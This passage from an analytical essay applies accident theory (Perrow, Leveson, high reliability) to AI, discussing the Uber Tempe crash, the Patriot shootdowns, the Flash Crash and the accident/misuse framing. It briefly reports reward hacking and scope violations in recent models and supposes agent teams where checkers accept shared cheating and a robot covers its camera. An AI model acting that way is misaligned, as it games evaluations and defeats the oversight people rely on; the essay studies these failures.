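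The crash resembles the organizational accidents Reason described, in which managers know of some weaknesses but not how they will combine. It is less like Vaughan's account of *Challenger*. NASA's staff followed their rules, but here the operator broke Uber's ban on phones, and Uber often ignored its own drug-testing policy.

Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote that the event "was not an accident", since accidents are unpredictable and this crash was "predictable and avoidable". His statement appears in a document labeled "Highway Accident Report". Leveson's definition allows for accidents that people expect, so a predictable crash can still be an accident in her sense.

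The remedies on this account are organizational. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also created a safety department and hired people with safety experience. The NTSB recommended that the government require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars and evaluate each one. Federal guidance had made the reports voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test self-driving cars in California alone.

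This description mainly leaves out the software. Better supervision would have made someone more likely to see the woman, but the car would still have failed to recognize her. Like Reason's examples, a single crash also cannot show how often the same neglect causes no harm.

The NTSB's evidence suggests that better software, the Volvo brake or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the crash. An investigator can therefore explain the crash correctly and still overlook the cheapest way to prevent the next one. Some researchers prefer methods that cover all the levels. In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight methods on the Uber crash and recommended AcciMap, a diagram that traces causes from government and company decisions down to events on the road.

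### An account written before the final report

In February 2019, nine months before the final report, the AI policy researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to argue that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, which comes from incentives and competition. They wrote that commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

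The final report shows that the vision system did fail. The car detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognize a person or predict that she would cross its path. The report also separates two decisions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat as one. The companies said the Volvo brake was disabled because of radar interference and conflicting commands. The worry about an oversensitive brake was about Uber's own system and led to the one-second delay.

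The NTSB mentions neither the competitors nor the chief executive when it explains these decisions, but this does not refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Its explanations came from the companies, and engineers can have a sound technical reason for a choice and also be under pressure to make it. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems in about nine months. Competition is a plausible reason why nobody had solved them earlier, though the final report does not establish it.

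The mistake about the vision system affects the policy advice. If the system had recognized the woman and the only problem had been that the brake was off, better machine learning would have been almost irrelevant. Because the system had not recognized her, both the software and the incentives needed attention.

### The 2016 categories and real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked whether the 2016 research problems describe what goes wrong outside the laboratory. They matched each of three of the five problems with real cases.

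Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with the Uber crash and a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot. The Tesla's system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it neither braked nor warned the driver, who had come to rely on it too much. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public and should have expected them to fail. They think the main problem was that people did not engage with the safety measures. Uber rarely monitored its operators, although it was able to, and the Tesla driver was not ready to override the system.

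They overstate the NTSB's finding when they write that it declared Uber's safety culture the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the safety culture as a contributing factor. The category also fits only loosely, because nothing in the final report suggests that the car in Tempe was trying a new action as part of its training, as the robot with the wet mop was. Uber itself was experimenting, by putting the car on the road to find out where the software failed.

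Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is Netflix, which ran a public contest to improve its film recommendations and was sued over the exposure of customers' private records. They conclude that a side effect isn't always an oversight by a well-meaning designer, because a company may know that it is harming people and consider the gain worth it. They also include harm from building a model, such as poor pay for the people who label training data. The 2016 definition doesn't count these harms as machine learning accidents, since no learning system behaved in an unintended way, so the Netflix case doesn't show a mistake in how the definition sorts accidents.

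For scalable oversight, they discuss a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Because of privacy laws, the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records, and its advice was often too general to be useful. It also adapted badly to new evidence. Doctors revised their guidelines in response to a promising new drug whose trial had included only four lung cancer patients, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

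Raji and Dobbe use this case to warn against training on substitutes for the real task, and they suggest that some tasks are unsuitable for machine learning. The 2016 paper makes a similar point about objectives that are hard to evaluate, so its original category fits fairly well. The case is weaker as an example of an accident, because no doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients and the loss was mostly money. The new drug cannot explain why the project ended, since Raji and Dobbe date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.

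They found that the reported causes were seldom a technical malfunction and more often a breakdown between the technology and the people around it. They chose a handful of cases to fit three categories, so the finding doesn't measure how common such breakdowns are. It does show that an investigator with only the 2016 vocabulary would have no word for a supervisor who never watches the videos.

### Good components in unsafe systems

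*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends this complaint to most AI safety research, arguing that researchers confuse the quality of a component with the safety of a system. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two categories apart. The title also refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers blamed drivers and roads for harm that better car design could have reduced.

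Kroll and colleagues draw on Leveson's work on accidents in which no component fails. Researchers can test a model for accuracy, bias or alignment without knowing where it will be used, but safety depends on the whole system, including the people who operate the model, the managers who set the deadlines, and whoever has the authority to stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary, but they deny that a high test score can establish that a system is safe.

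Automation complacency can leave a system no safer after one of its components improves. Suppose a driving system fails to recognize 100 out of 100,000 pedestrians, and its operator spends 34% of the time looking down, as the operator in Tempe did while the car was moving. If the two are independent, both the software and the operator miss 34 pedestrians. Suppose engineers then improve the software so that it misses only 50. If operators trust the new version more and look down 68% of the time, both still miss 34, although a benchmark would show that the software's misses had halved. All these numbers except the 34% of time spent looking down are invented, and real operators' attention might not fall so much.

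Kroll and colleagues also discuss the Uber crash, although they mistakenly call the woman a bicyclist. They describe the operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide, as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The NTSB partly agrees, since it concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation. But the operator had also chosen to watch a television show, so her inattention went well beyond the ordinary difficulty of monitoring.

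One proposed remedy comes from how large internet companies keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but the rules discourage it. Uber could have had a similar rule to suspend testing if random checks found more than a few operators on their phones.

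Kroll and colleagues are less clear about which kind of accident they mean. They call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl result from unforeseeable interactions, arguing that people knew of the dangers and did not act. Elsewhere they cite Perrow for the claim that disasters arise from unforeseen interactions between components that work correctly, with Chernobyl as the example. A disaster can involve both known dangers and unforeseen interactions, but the remedies differ. Someone needs the power to make a company listen if it ignored a warning, while a simpler design or more time to respond would help more if nobody had a warning to give.

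Another of their examples supports the machine learning approach. A health care model was supposed to identify patients who needed extra care, but it used the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues rightly present this as a failure to perceive risk, but the model also had a wrong objective in the 2016 sense. The direct repair is to train it on a better measure of illness.

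Machine learning researchers could reply that analyzing the whole system does not tell anyone how to train a model to do what people want. A safety engineer can write down the requirement that a car must brake for any person in the road. In a conventional program, developers would then write rules that meet the requirement. But nobody can write a rule that picks out every person from camera and lidar readings, which is why developers use learning systems. Someone still has to choose the examples and the objective, and find out whether the model learned to recognize people or only people in crosswalks.

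Kroll and colleagues partly concede this by listing as an open question whether Leveson's methods need to change for AI systems, which developers often specify through examples instead of explicit procedures. How much the gap matters depends on the rest of the system around the model. In Tempe, a second person in the car could have compensated for software that did not recognize a woman pushing a bicycle, because almost anyone could have seen her. Where people cannot easily tell that a model's output is wrong, a second person provides much less protection, and safety depends more on the model's training.

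## Whether AI systems meet Perrow's conditions

Some writers argue that neither better training nor better supervision can rule out serious accidents with AI, because AI systems are complex and tightly coupled, as nuclear plants are, and must therefore have the kind of accident Perrow described. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, gave the fullest version of this argument in 2018. He combined the two meanings of "accident" by applying Perrow's theory of interacting failures to the errors that machine learning researchers study.

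### Autonomous weapons

Maas took much of his material from Scharre (2016), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report on weapons that would choose their own targets. Scharre argued that engineers could make such weapons safer but never completely safe, because nobody can foresee every way a complex weapon might interact with its operators and surroundings. The report came out in February 2016, four months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

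Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24, a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft did not correct the error, and the operator trusted the computer and authorized the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. On April 2, a Patriot reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired when the operator switched it from standby to "ready". The missile hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot, and Army investigators could not explain why it had targeted that plane.

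Scharre treats both as normal accidents, but only the loss of the Navy fighter fits Perrow's definition well. In that case, unexpected interference combined with a setting that the operator had forgotten or never understood. The Tornado's loss fits less well because the identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Uber similarly knew about dangers and left them alone. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software, and criticizes both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory for the scope of their analysis.

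Scharre also worried about weapons that share the same software. Every weapon in a fleet could make the same mistake, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. This would be a *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause disables several things that seemed independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for example, tsunami waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. A software fault in a fleet of weapons could do enormous harm, but in Perrow's scheme it is one design failure that occurs many times. It becomes part of a system accident only if it combines with another failure.

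### Maas's premises

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extended the argument from weapons to AI in general. He reasoned as follows:

1. AI systems are complex and opaque. They contain hidden interactions, and nobody can fully predict or explain what a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern AI) will do.
2. Many of them are tightly coupled, and so fast that people cannot stop an error before it spreads.
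3. Safety measures add parts that can themselves fail, and they encourage operators to trust the system too much.
4. Developers and operators have goals other than safety, and competition pushes them to deploy systems they have hardly tested.

Maas concludes that large, cascading errors are inevitable, but in the body of the paper he says only that it is "plausible" that many AI applications are more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

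He calls the research program of Amodei and colleagues valuable but still at an early stage. He then argues that because errors in AI systems keep recurring, regulators must treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". This inference needs more support than he gives it, because recurring errors usually come from a persistent fault that engineers can look for, such as a gap in the training data, whereas Perrow's theory is about failures that seldom occur together.

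### Opacity and interacting parts

In his conclusion, Maas writes of "tightly coupled, opaque systems", using "opaque" where Perrow uses "complex", as if the words were interchangeable. A model is opaque if people can't work out why it produces its outputs, whereas interactive complexity depends on how parts affect one another.

A system can be opaque without being interactively complex, and vice versa. Suppose engineers at the invented pharmacy replaced the model with a simple program whose every rule they could read. The database breakdown would still blur the pictures and disable the dose check at the same time, so the pharmacy would be as interactively complex as before. If they instead kept the opaque model and separated the scanner from the database, the model would still misread some prescriptions for reasons nobody understood, but the checking program would catch a tenfold overdose.

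Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, treat a model's size as a sign of complexity and note that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights. They also discuss machine translation, which used to be a chain of separate programs. One might label the parts of speech, another replace the words, and another work out the word endings, and engineers could check the output of each. Now a single network does the whole job, which Bianchi and colleagues see as more dangerous because engineers can no longer check the intermediate steps. In Perrow's terms the change has mixed effects, since there are fewer separate components to interact but also fewer measurements for finding errors.

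Maas's premise seems more plausible if a model's weights count as parts. They affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and the results can be very surprising. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions image classifiers that give a wrong answer after someone changes a single pixel. On this reading, one model is an interactively complex system. But a system accident also requires at least two failures, and it is hard to say which weight has failed when every weight has the value that training gave it. An investigator would probably find only one failure, in the training or the objective function.

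Opacity still matters to Perrow's theory, because he thought a system became more complex when nobody fully understood one of its processes. If a hospital or power grid uses an opaque model and something else goes wrong, the staff will find it harder to work out what is happening. Maas adds that operators may not know what a near miss looks like in such a model, so they may get few warnings before a serious accident.

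A learning component can also interact unexpectedly with the machinery it controls. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a problem that emerged as engineers adopted more advanced computer controls in the 1970s and 1980s. Some controllers adjusted themselves based on how a plant responded to them. When the plant ran smoothly for a long time, its behavior varied too little for the controller to learn from, and the controller's estimates slowly drifted. The plant would then suddenly start to oscillate, which gave the controller enough information to correct its estimates, and the plant settled down again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant, and operators who had never heard of bursting could not understand what was happening. Bursting is a better example of interactive complexity than a large number of weights, because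 two separate components affected each other in a way nobody had planned.

### Speed and slack

Maas supports his second premise with examples from high-frequency trading, cyberattacks and combat, where AI systems act faster than people can follow. But a system can be fast without being tightly coupled. If a model produces a thousand recommendations in a second but they wait on a clerk's desk for a week, people have plenty of time to find a mistake.

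*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought that such an organization could still be highly reliable if people carefully checked every alarm. He contrasted this with a proposal to build face recognition into the body cameras of US police, where an officer confronting someone who might be armed would have no time to check. Without that slack, a model that could be used safely at the events could cause a death on the street.

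Maas accepts this point and exempts slow uses with human review, such as software that advises courts on sentencing. He regards bias in such software as "a real and pressing problem", but thinks its errors are unlikely to cascade because officials have time to notice them before acting.

The exemption is reasonable, but it depends on officials using the time they have. Maas warns that people may approve a machine's requests out of habit, as the Patriot's operator did, and that a human reviewer may do little more than take the blame. Slow systems can also cause harm. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved to death. Starvation takes weeks, so there was time to correct the decision, and Maas's argument about cascading errors hardly applies.

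Bianchi and colleagues also conceded that "AI models are not tightly coupled", because few systems at the time connected one model to another. They expected this to change. A panelist at a recent conference had suggested combining self-driving cars with language models so that passengers could talk to the car. A misunderstanding could then affect the braking. Bianchi and colleagues suggested a screen asking the passenger to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling without improving either model.

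### Safety measures and competition

Maas's third premise, that safety measures add complexity, comes directly from Perrow. Williams and Yampolskiy apply it to tools that explain an AI system's behavior. In one experiment they describe, a simulated household robot gave reasons for failing at a task, such as an object being too far away. The explanations were right about 90% of the time and helped inexperienced users fix the problem. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy compare it to two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting readings.

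Whether such a tool is worth having depends partly on how much time its users have. Suppose it explains 100 failures, 90 of them correctly, and each correct explanation saves ten minutes while each wrong one wastes an hour. The tool saves 900 minutes and wastes 600, so it would be worth having in a household. In a plant where an hour's delay can destroy the reactor, the ten mistakes might matter more than all the time saved. Dietterich's proposals carry a similar risk. He would like AI systems to monitor their human colleagues for complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. A false alarm would then stop the work, which is harmless in an office but may be harmful in an operating room.

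The premise therefore gives engineers a reason to test safety measures carefully, but it doesn't show that the measures do more harm than good.

One of the two effects of competition that the fourth premise combines is pressure to hurry. If a company skips its tests to beat a rival and somebody dies, the company could have prevented the accident by doing the tests. Perrow thought such pressure caused more small failures, but he did not make it a condition of system accidents. A race therefore makes accidents more likely, but not inevitable in his sense.

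Competitors also interfere with each other's systems, which does increase interactive complexity. Scharre points out that everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an army has enemies who want its systems to fail. Rivals keep their programs secret, so nobody can test beforehand how those programs will interact. If one side's program becomes predictable, the other side can exploit it.

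Maas makes a second exception for fields such as healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved has an interest in safety and can share lessons. This is difficult to reconcile with Perrow, whose leading examples come from such fields. Everyone at Three Mile Island wanted to avoid a meltdown, so if a shared interest in safety were enough, Perrow would have been wrong about nuclear power. Here Maas is closer to the high reliability researchers, who thought that prioritizing safety and learning could make up for dangerous technology.

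### What retraining can remove

"Inevitable" can mean that anything possible will happen eventually. Scharre reasons this way about the Patriot. The US had deployed 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there may have been millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly plane for a target. If there were two million such occasions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one fatal mistake would be about 86%. If the chance on each occasion were ten times smaller, the overall chance would be about 18%.

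This reasoning applies to any imperfect device that people use often enough, even one that is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Perrow made the stronger claim that in some systems nobody can find all the dangerous combinations and repairs tend to create new ones. To apply this claim to machine learning accidents, Maas would have to show that something similar happens when developers correct a model.

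In one respect, a model is easier to correct than a power plant. If a robot ignores vases because its reward function leaves them out, its makers can change the reward, retrain the robot and send the new version to every customer. Maas himself describes AI as more "flexible" than a nuclear plant. But retraining adjusts many weights at once, so it can damage behavior that was fine before.

Suppose a model has 20 dangerous faults, and each round of retraining removes two that the engineers have found. If each round also introduces one new dangerous fault, the model will be free of them after about 20 rounds. If each round introduces two, the total will stay at 20. Perrow's pessimism applies only in the second case, and Maas presents no evidence about which case is realistic.

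The 2026 evidence on reward hacking is mixed. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permitted scope in a test that its predecessor often failed, which suggests that the fault can be removed. But cheating in one text game did not predict cheating in another, so a developer could stop the behavior in a test without stopping it elsewhere.

Williams and Yampolskiy add a practical objection from Shrivastava and colleagues, that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". An accident that is bound to happen within a thousand years hardly matters if the owners will close the plant in forty. Companies replace AI models much sooner, but this reduces the risk only if the next model doesn't have the same weaknesses.

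### How Perrow's theory changed in the retelling

Many writers on AI change Perrow's theory when they summarize it, usually by dropping one of the two conditions. Williams and Yampolskiy write that "at a large enough scale, any system" will produce normal accidents, which would include the post office, a system Perrow placed in the safest corner of his chart. They state both conditions correctly in the next paragraph, so the broader claim may just be careless wording, but a reader could easily quote it as Perrow's view.

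Dietterich summarizes Perrow as arguing that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. Dietterich does not mention coupling, even though his own body camera example depends on it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also attributes unavoidable accidents to complexity alone, and then reports Maas's reasons for thinking that AI is prone to them. It does recommend slower interactions and less integration of AI into important functions, which would loosen the coupling. Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow for the idea that failure is a "normal" behavior that designers did not foresee, but they name neither condition.

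Developers who overlook coupling can miss some easy remedies. Perrow considered accidents inevitable only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so a developer who cannot simplify a neural network can still loosen the coupling by adding a delay, a confirmation screen or a limit on what the model controls.

Other writers have added to the list of normal accidents. Scharre includes the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia* on the grounds that nobody had anticipated the failure of the O-rings or the danger from falling foam, but NASA had known about both problems for years. Maas repeats the two examples and cites Perrow's 1984 book for them, although both accidents happened later. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow considered it avoidable. These mistakes make the theory look better confirmed than it is. They also make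 it easier to excuse managers who ignored a warning, because the accidents seem inevitable.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, keep Perrow's distinction between normal accidents and other accidents. They name both of his conditions and report that he did not count Bhopal, *Challenger* or Chernobyl as normal accidents. They recommend learning from organizations with good safety records as well as from disasters. They do not claim that AI systems already meet Perrow's conditions, and their report is mostly about future systems, many of which would involve several AIs or several groups of people.

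### The Flash Crash

The case for applying Perrow's theory to AI is stronger when many automated systems interact. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US share prices, lost nearly 10% within minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published that September, found that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index, 75,000 contracts in all. The program's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

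This rule made the program sell faster when trading volume rose. As an invented example, suppose traders exchange 40,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 3,600 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, then begin passing contracts among themselves, and the volume doubles. The program now sells 7,200 contracts a minute, although no new buyers want to keep them. Scharre reports that the actual sale took 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours.

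The program probably could not have caused the crash in a calm market. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, wrote that "there was no one culprit". His *Crash Cart* (2010) describes a market that was already nervous about economic news from Europe and running short of buyers when the sale began. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption from one market to the next within minutes.

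*The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records for the same type of contract, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded as they had on the three previous days. This doesn't conflict with Perrow's theory, because a part can work normally and still contribute to an accident when conditions change. Scharre interprets several analyses as showing that automated trading at least made the crash worse, and he notes that the official explanation is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions that led to the crash.

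Even with this uncertainty, the Flash Crash fits Perrow's definition better than the crash in Tempe. Different firms' programs affected one another in a way nobody had planned, and people had only minutes to respond. But the Flash Crash provides little support for Maas's premise about opacity. The rule to sell 9% of the last minute's volume was easy to understand, and the danger came from how it interacted with the rest of the market.

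Better training would not have helped either, because the selling program followed a fixed rule. Regulators added slack instead, with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre warns that this remedy has no equivalent in war, where nobody can order both sides to pause.

### Learning systems that work together

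The selling program in the Flash Crash did not learn, but some learning systems also have several interdependent parts. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, a system that captions pictures. One part detects objects, a language model produces captions, and a third part ranks them. Small errors in each part can interact and together cause a failure.

This is closer to Perrow's idea than a single opaque model is, because separate parts each contribute an error. But people usually have plenty of time to correct a bad caption, and engineers can foresee some of the combinations of errors and so guard against them. Pandora's designers, for example, trained a second, much simpler model on the same inputs to predict what kind of failure would occur.

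A team of AI agents can also fail because its members share a flaw. Suppose five agents run on the same model, which learned in training to cheat on difficult tasks. An agent that checks another's work may accept cheating because it would have cheated too. The team's failure then comes from one fault repeated in all five agents, as in Scharre's fleet of weapons, rather than from different failures interacting.

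The direct fix is to retrain the model. Loosening the coupling, for instance by delaying the team's results for a day, would help only if someone without the same habit reviewed the work during the delay.

Each member of a team may also leave the checking to the others. Critch and Krueger warn of such a "diffusion of responsibility" when several groups of people govern an AI system together, even over dangers that concern all of them. The same could happen among agents.

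An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a team worse than a single agent. Suppose one agent working alone checks for a certain danger 80% of the time, so it misses the danger in 20% of cases. If five agents each independently checked 80% of the time, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But if each relies on the others and checks only 25% of the time, all five miss it in about 24% of cases.

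High reliability researchers would recognize this problem more readily than Perrow would. On the aircraft carriers they studied, several people watched the same dangerous operation and each felt responsible for it. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that organizational remedies helped: naming one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. If assigning responsibility makes a team safer, at least some of its failures were avoidable.

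Agents can also interfere with one another when none of them malfunctions. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, and one involved Wikipedia bots that made competing edits because their creators wanted different things. Similarly, if several farmers draw water from the same well and each has an agent that looks after only that farmer's crops, the well can run dry even though every agent does its job. This outcome fits Leveson's account of accidents without a failed component, but economists have long known that people overuse shared resources, so the interaction is hardly unanticipated.

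Maas recommended giving AI systems different designs so that an error in one would not make the rest fail, but that would not solve this problem. A single agent that serves all the farmers can divide the water sensibly, but if it has a fault, they all suffer at once. Agents with different designs could avoid that danger but still need some rule for sharing the well.

Critch and Krueger give a hypothetical example that is closer to a system accident. Suppose every agent in a large network has a safe shutdown procedure, and engineers have tested each procedure separately. If all the agents shut down together, losing all their work at once could be dangerous. If a few agents miss the command, they may keep doing things that were safe only while the others were working. Critch and Krueger compare them to pilots who take off while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. Researchers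 could look for such interactions by shutting down part of a simulated network and watching what the remaining agents do.

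## Foresight, blame and the division between accident and misuse

While Maas was applying Perrow's theory to AI, many writers on AI policy used "accident" more loosely, for almost any harm from AI that was not misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. Accidents were "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways".

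### One half of a pair

Amodei and colleagues had attributed accidents to a wrong objective or faulty training. Once "accident" meant whatever was not misuse, the term no longer implied a particular cause. It also had to cover more. Karnofsky had put effects such as unemployment in a separate class, and a division into two has no such class.

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the risks differently, into strategic risks, which depend on how influential people and organizations react to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want. Unlike "accident", neither term suggests that nobody is to blame or that nobody foresaw the harm.

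The division into accident and misuse also combines the question of whether anybody wants the harm with the question of whether the system behaves as its designers intended. This leaves no obvious label for cases where the system behaves as intended and causes harm that nobody wants, or where it behaves in unintended ways and causes harm that somebody wants.

| | The system behaves as its designers intended | The system does something its designers did not intend |
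|---|---|---|
| **Somebody wants to do harm** | Misuse: a terrorist uses a drone's navigation software to deliver a bomb | Unclear: a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI and loses control of it |
| **Nobody wants to do harm** | Unclear: companies automate so many jobs that millions of people are out of work | Accident: a household robot, told to cook something for dinner, cooks the cat |

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that the dictator's case is an accident, because what people want an AI to do does not matter if they cannot make it do that. The unemployment case is an accident if "accident" means harm that nobody wanted, but not if the term requires the AI to misbehave.

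### "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk"

The cat comes from *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Lee Sharkey's October 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sharkey urged people who worried about AI to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". He argued openly that words shape policy debates, as "gun control" and "gun violence prevention" do, and that the AI safety community was choosing its words badly.

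Sharkey objected that "AI risk" had several meanings. It could mean one danger among many or the danger from AI in general, but prominent organizations also used it specifically for the risk of a catastrophic accident. A skeptic who rejected "AI risk" in that narrow sense therefore seemed to be denying every danger. Sharkey thought most informed skeptics did worry about small accidents. If everyone talked about accidents instead, skeptics and people worried about catastrophe would disagree only about how large an accident could be, and both could support research on preventing them.

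Sharkey's examples of accidents form a scale with no upper limit. They include court algorithms that developers have inadvertently trained to be racist, a self-driving car crash caused by an algorithm, the Flash Crash, the robot that cooks the cat, an AI that foments war to increase profits, and finally a paperclip maximizer. He hoped that newcomers who would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction could reach the idea "by simple, believable steps of induction", and that they would understand at once from the word "accident" that nobody had to be malicious.

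He expected practical benefits too. An official in a hierarchical ministry might be afraid to mention human extinction, but a discussion of accidents would include the largest ones unless somebody left them out. Sharkey also pointed out that engineers work to prevent bridge collapses and do not speak of "bridge risk". If AI researchers had a similarly concrete name for what they should prevent, they might see prevention as part of their job.

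The scale is better for starting a conversation than for making an argument. Sharkey used the 2016 paper's broadest wording, which mentions only poor design, so he could include the Flash Crash even though the selling program followed a fixed rule. The examples have little in common except that nobody wanted the result. A robot that cooks a cat is evidence that people give careless instructions, but it is very weak evidence about whether a machine could become powerful enough to turn the Earth into paperclips.

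One commenter made the related objection that AI researchers would readily agree that they want to prevent accidents, perhaps with self-driving cars in mind, and Sharkey's allies might then count them as supporters of a particular program of work on superintelligence. In the commenter's view, the new term would draw fewer funny looks only by confusing the issues. Another commenter worried that robotics researchers, whose machines constantly bump into things, could seek funding by claiming to prevent AI accidents, much as chemists had relabeled their work as nanotechnology when that was fashionable. Sharkey thought this unlikely, and he expected work on superintelligence to get less funding if it had to compete as a separate field.

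The most important objection came from a commenter who argued that "accident" suggests a single departure from normal behavior, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that its normal behavior would be destructive. The commenter thought fixing bugs would not help, because nobody knows how to specify a goal that a very capable system could safely follow to the letter.

The cleaning robot that covers its camera is a small example of this, because it does so every day. Suppose an employee slips on spilled coffee on Thursday. The fall is a single event, but the robot had behaved the same way since Monday. The 2016 definition covers this case because a wrong objective is a lasting feature of the robot, so the commenter's objection is to the associations of the word "accident". Those associations can still mislead an inspector looking for accidents, who would start with Thursday's fall even though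 the cloth was already over the camera on Monday.

### Before the last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected instead that both labels direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", meaning either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers who think this way tend to favor measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for the culprits.

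Their main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railroad schedules forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into an enormous war. The railroads worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railroads mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration of their idea than as evidence for it.

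AI could change incentives in a similar way. A country with nuclear weapons deters attacks partly because it could still retaliate after being hit. If AI helped rivals find its hidden submarines and missiles, the country might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis. A war started this way could break out without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

Incentives also affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Military planners can fully understand that such weapons are prone to accidents and still feel they need them.

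A *structural risk* is one that would remain even if a single person or firm behaved differently. Taking AI away from a terrorist reduces the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer reduces the risk of accidents, but neither helps much if the situation pushes someone else to take the same risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

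An invented example shows that this is a matter of degree. Suppose five firms are about to release AI systems that they have hardly tested, and each release has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If all five release, the overall risk is about 41%. If one firm doesn't release, the risk falls to about 34%. But if the first firm to release takes the whole market and the others give up, the risk is 10% whoever wins, so one firm's caution makes no difference. A rule that made every firm test more, and so cut the risk of each release to 1%, would reduce the overall risk in both cases, to about 5% if all five released and to 1% if only the winner did.

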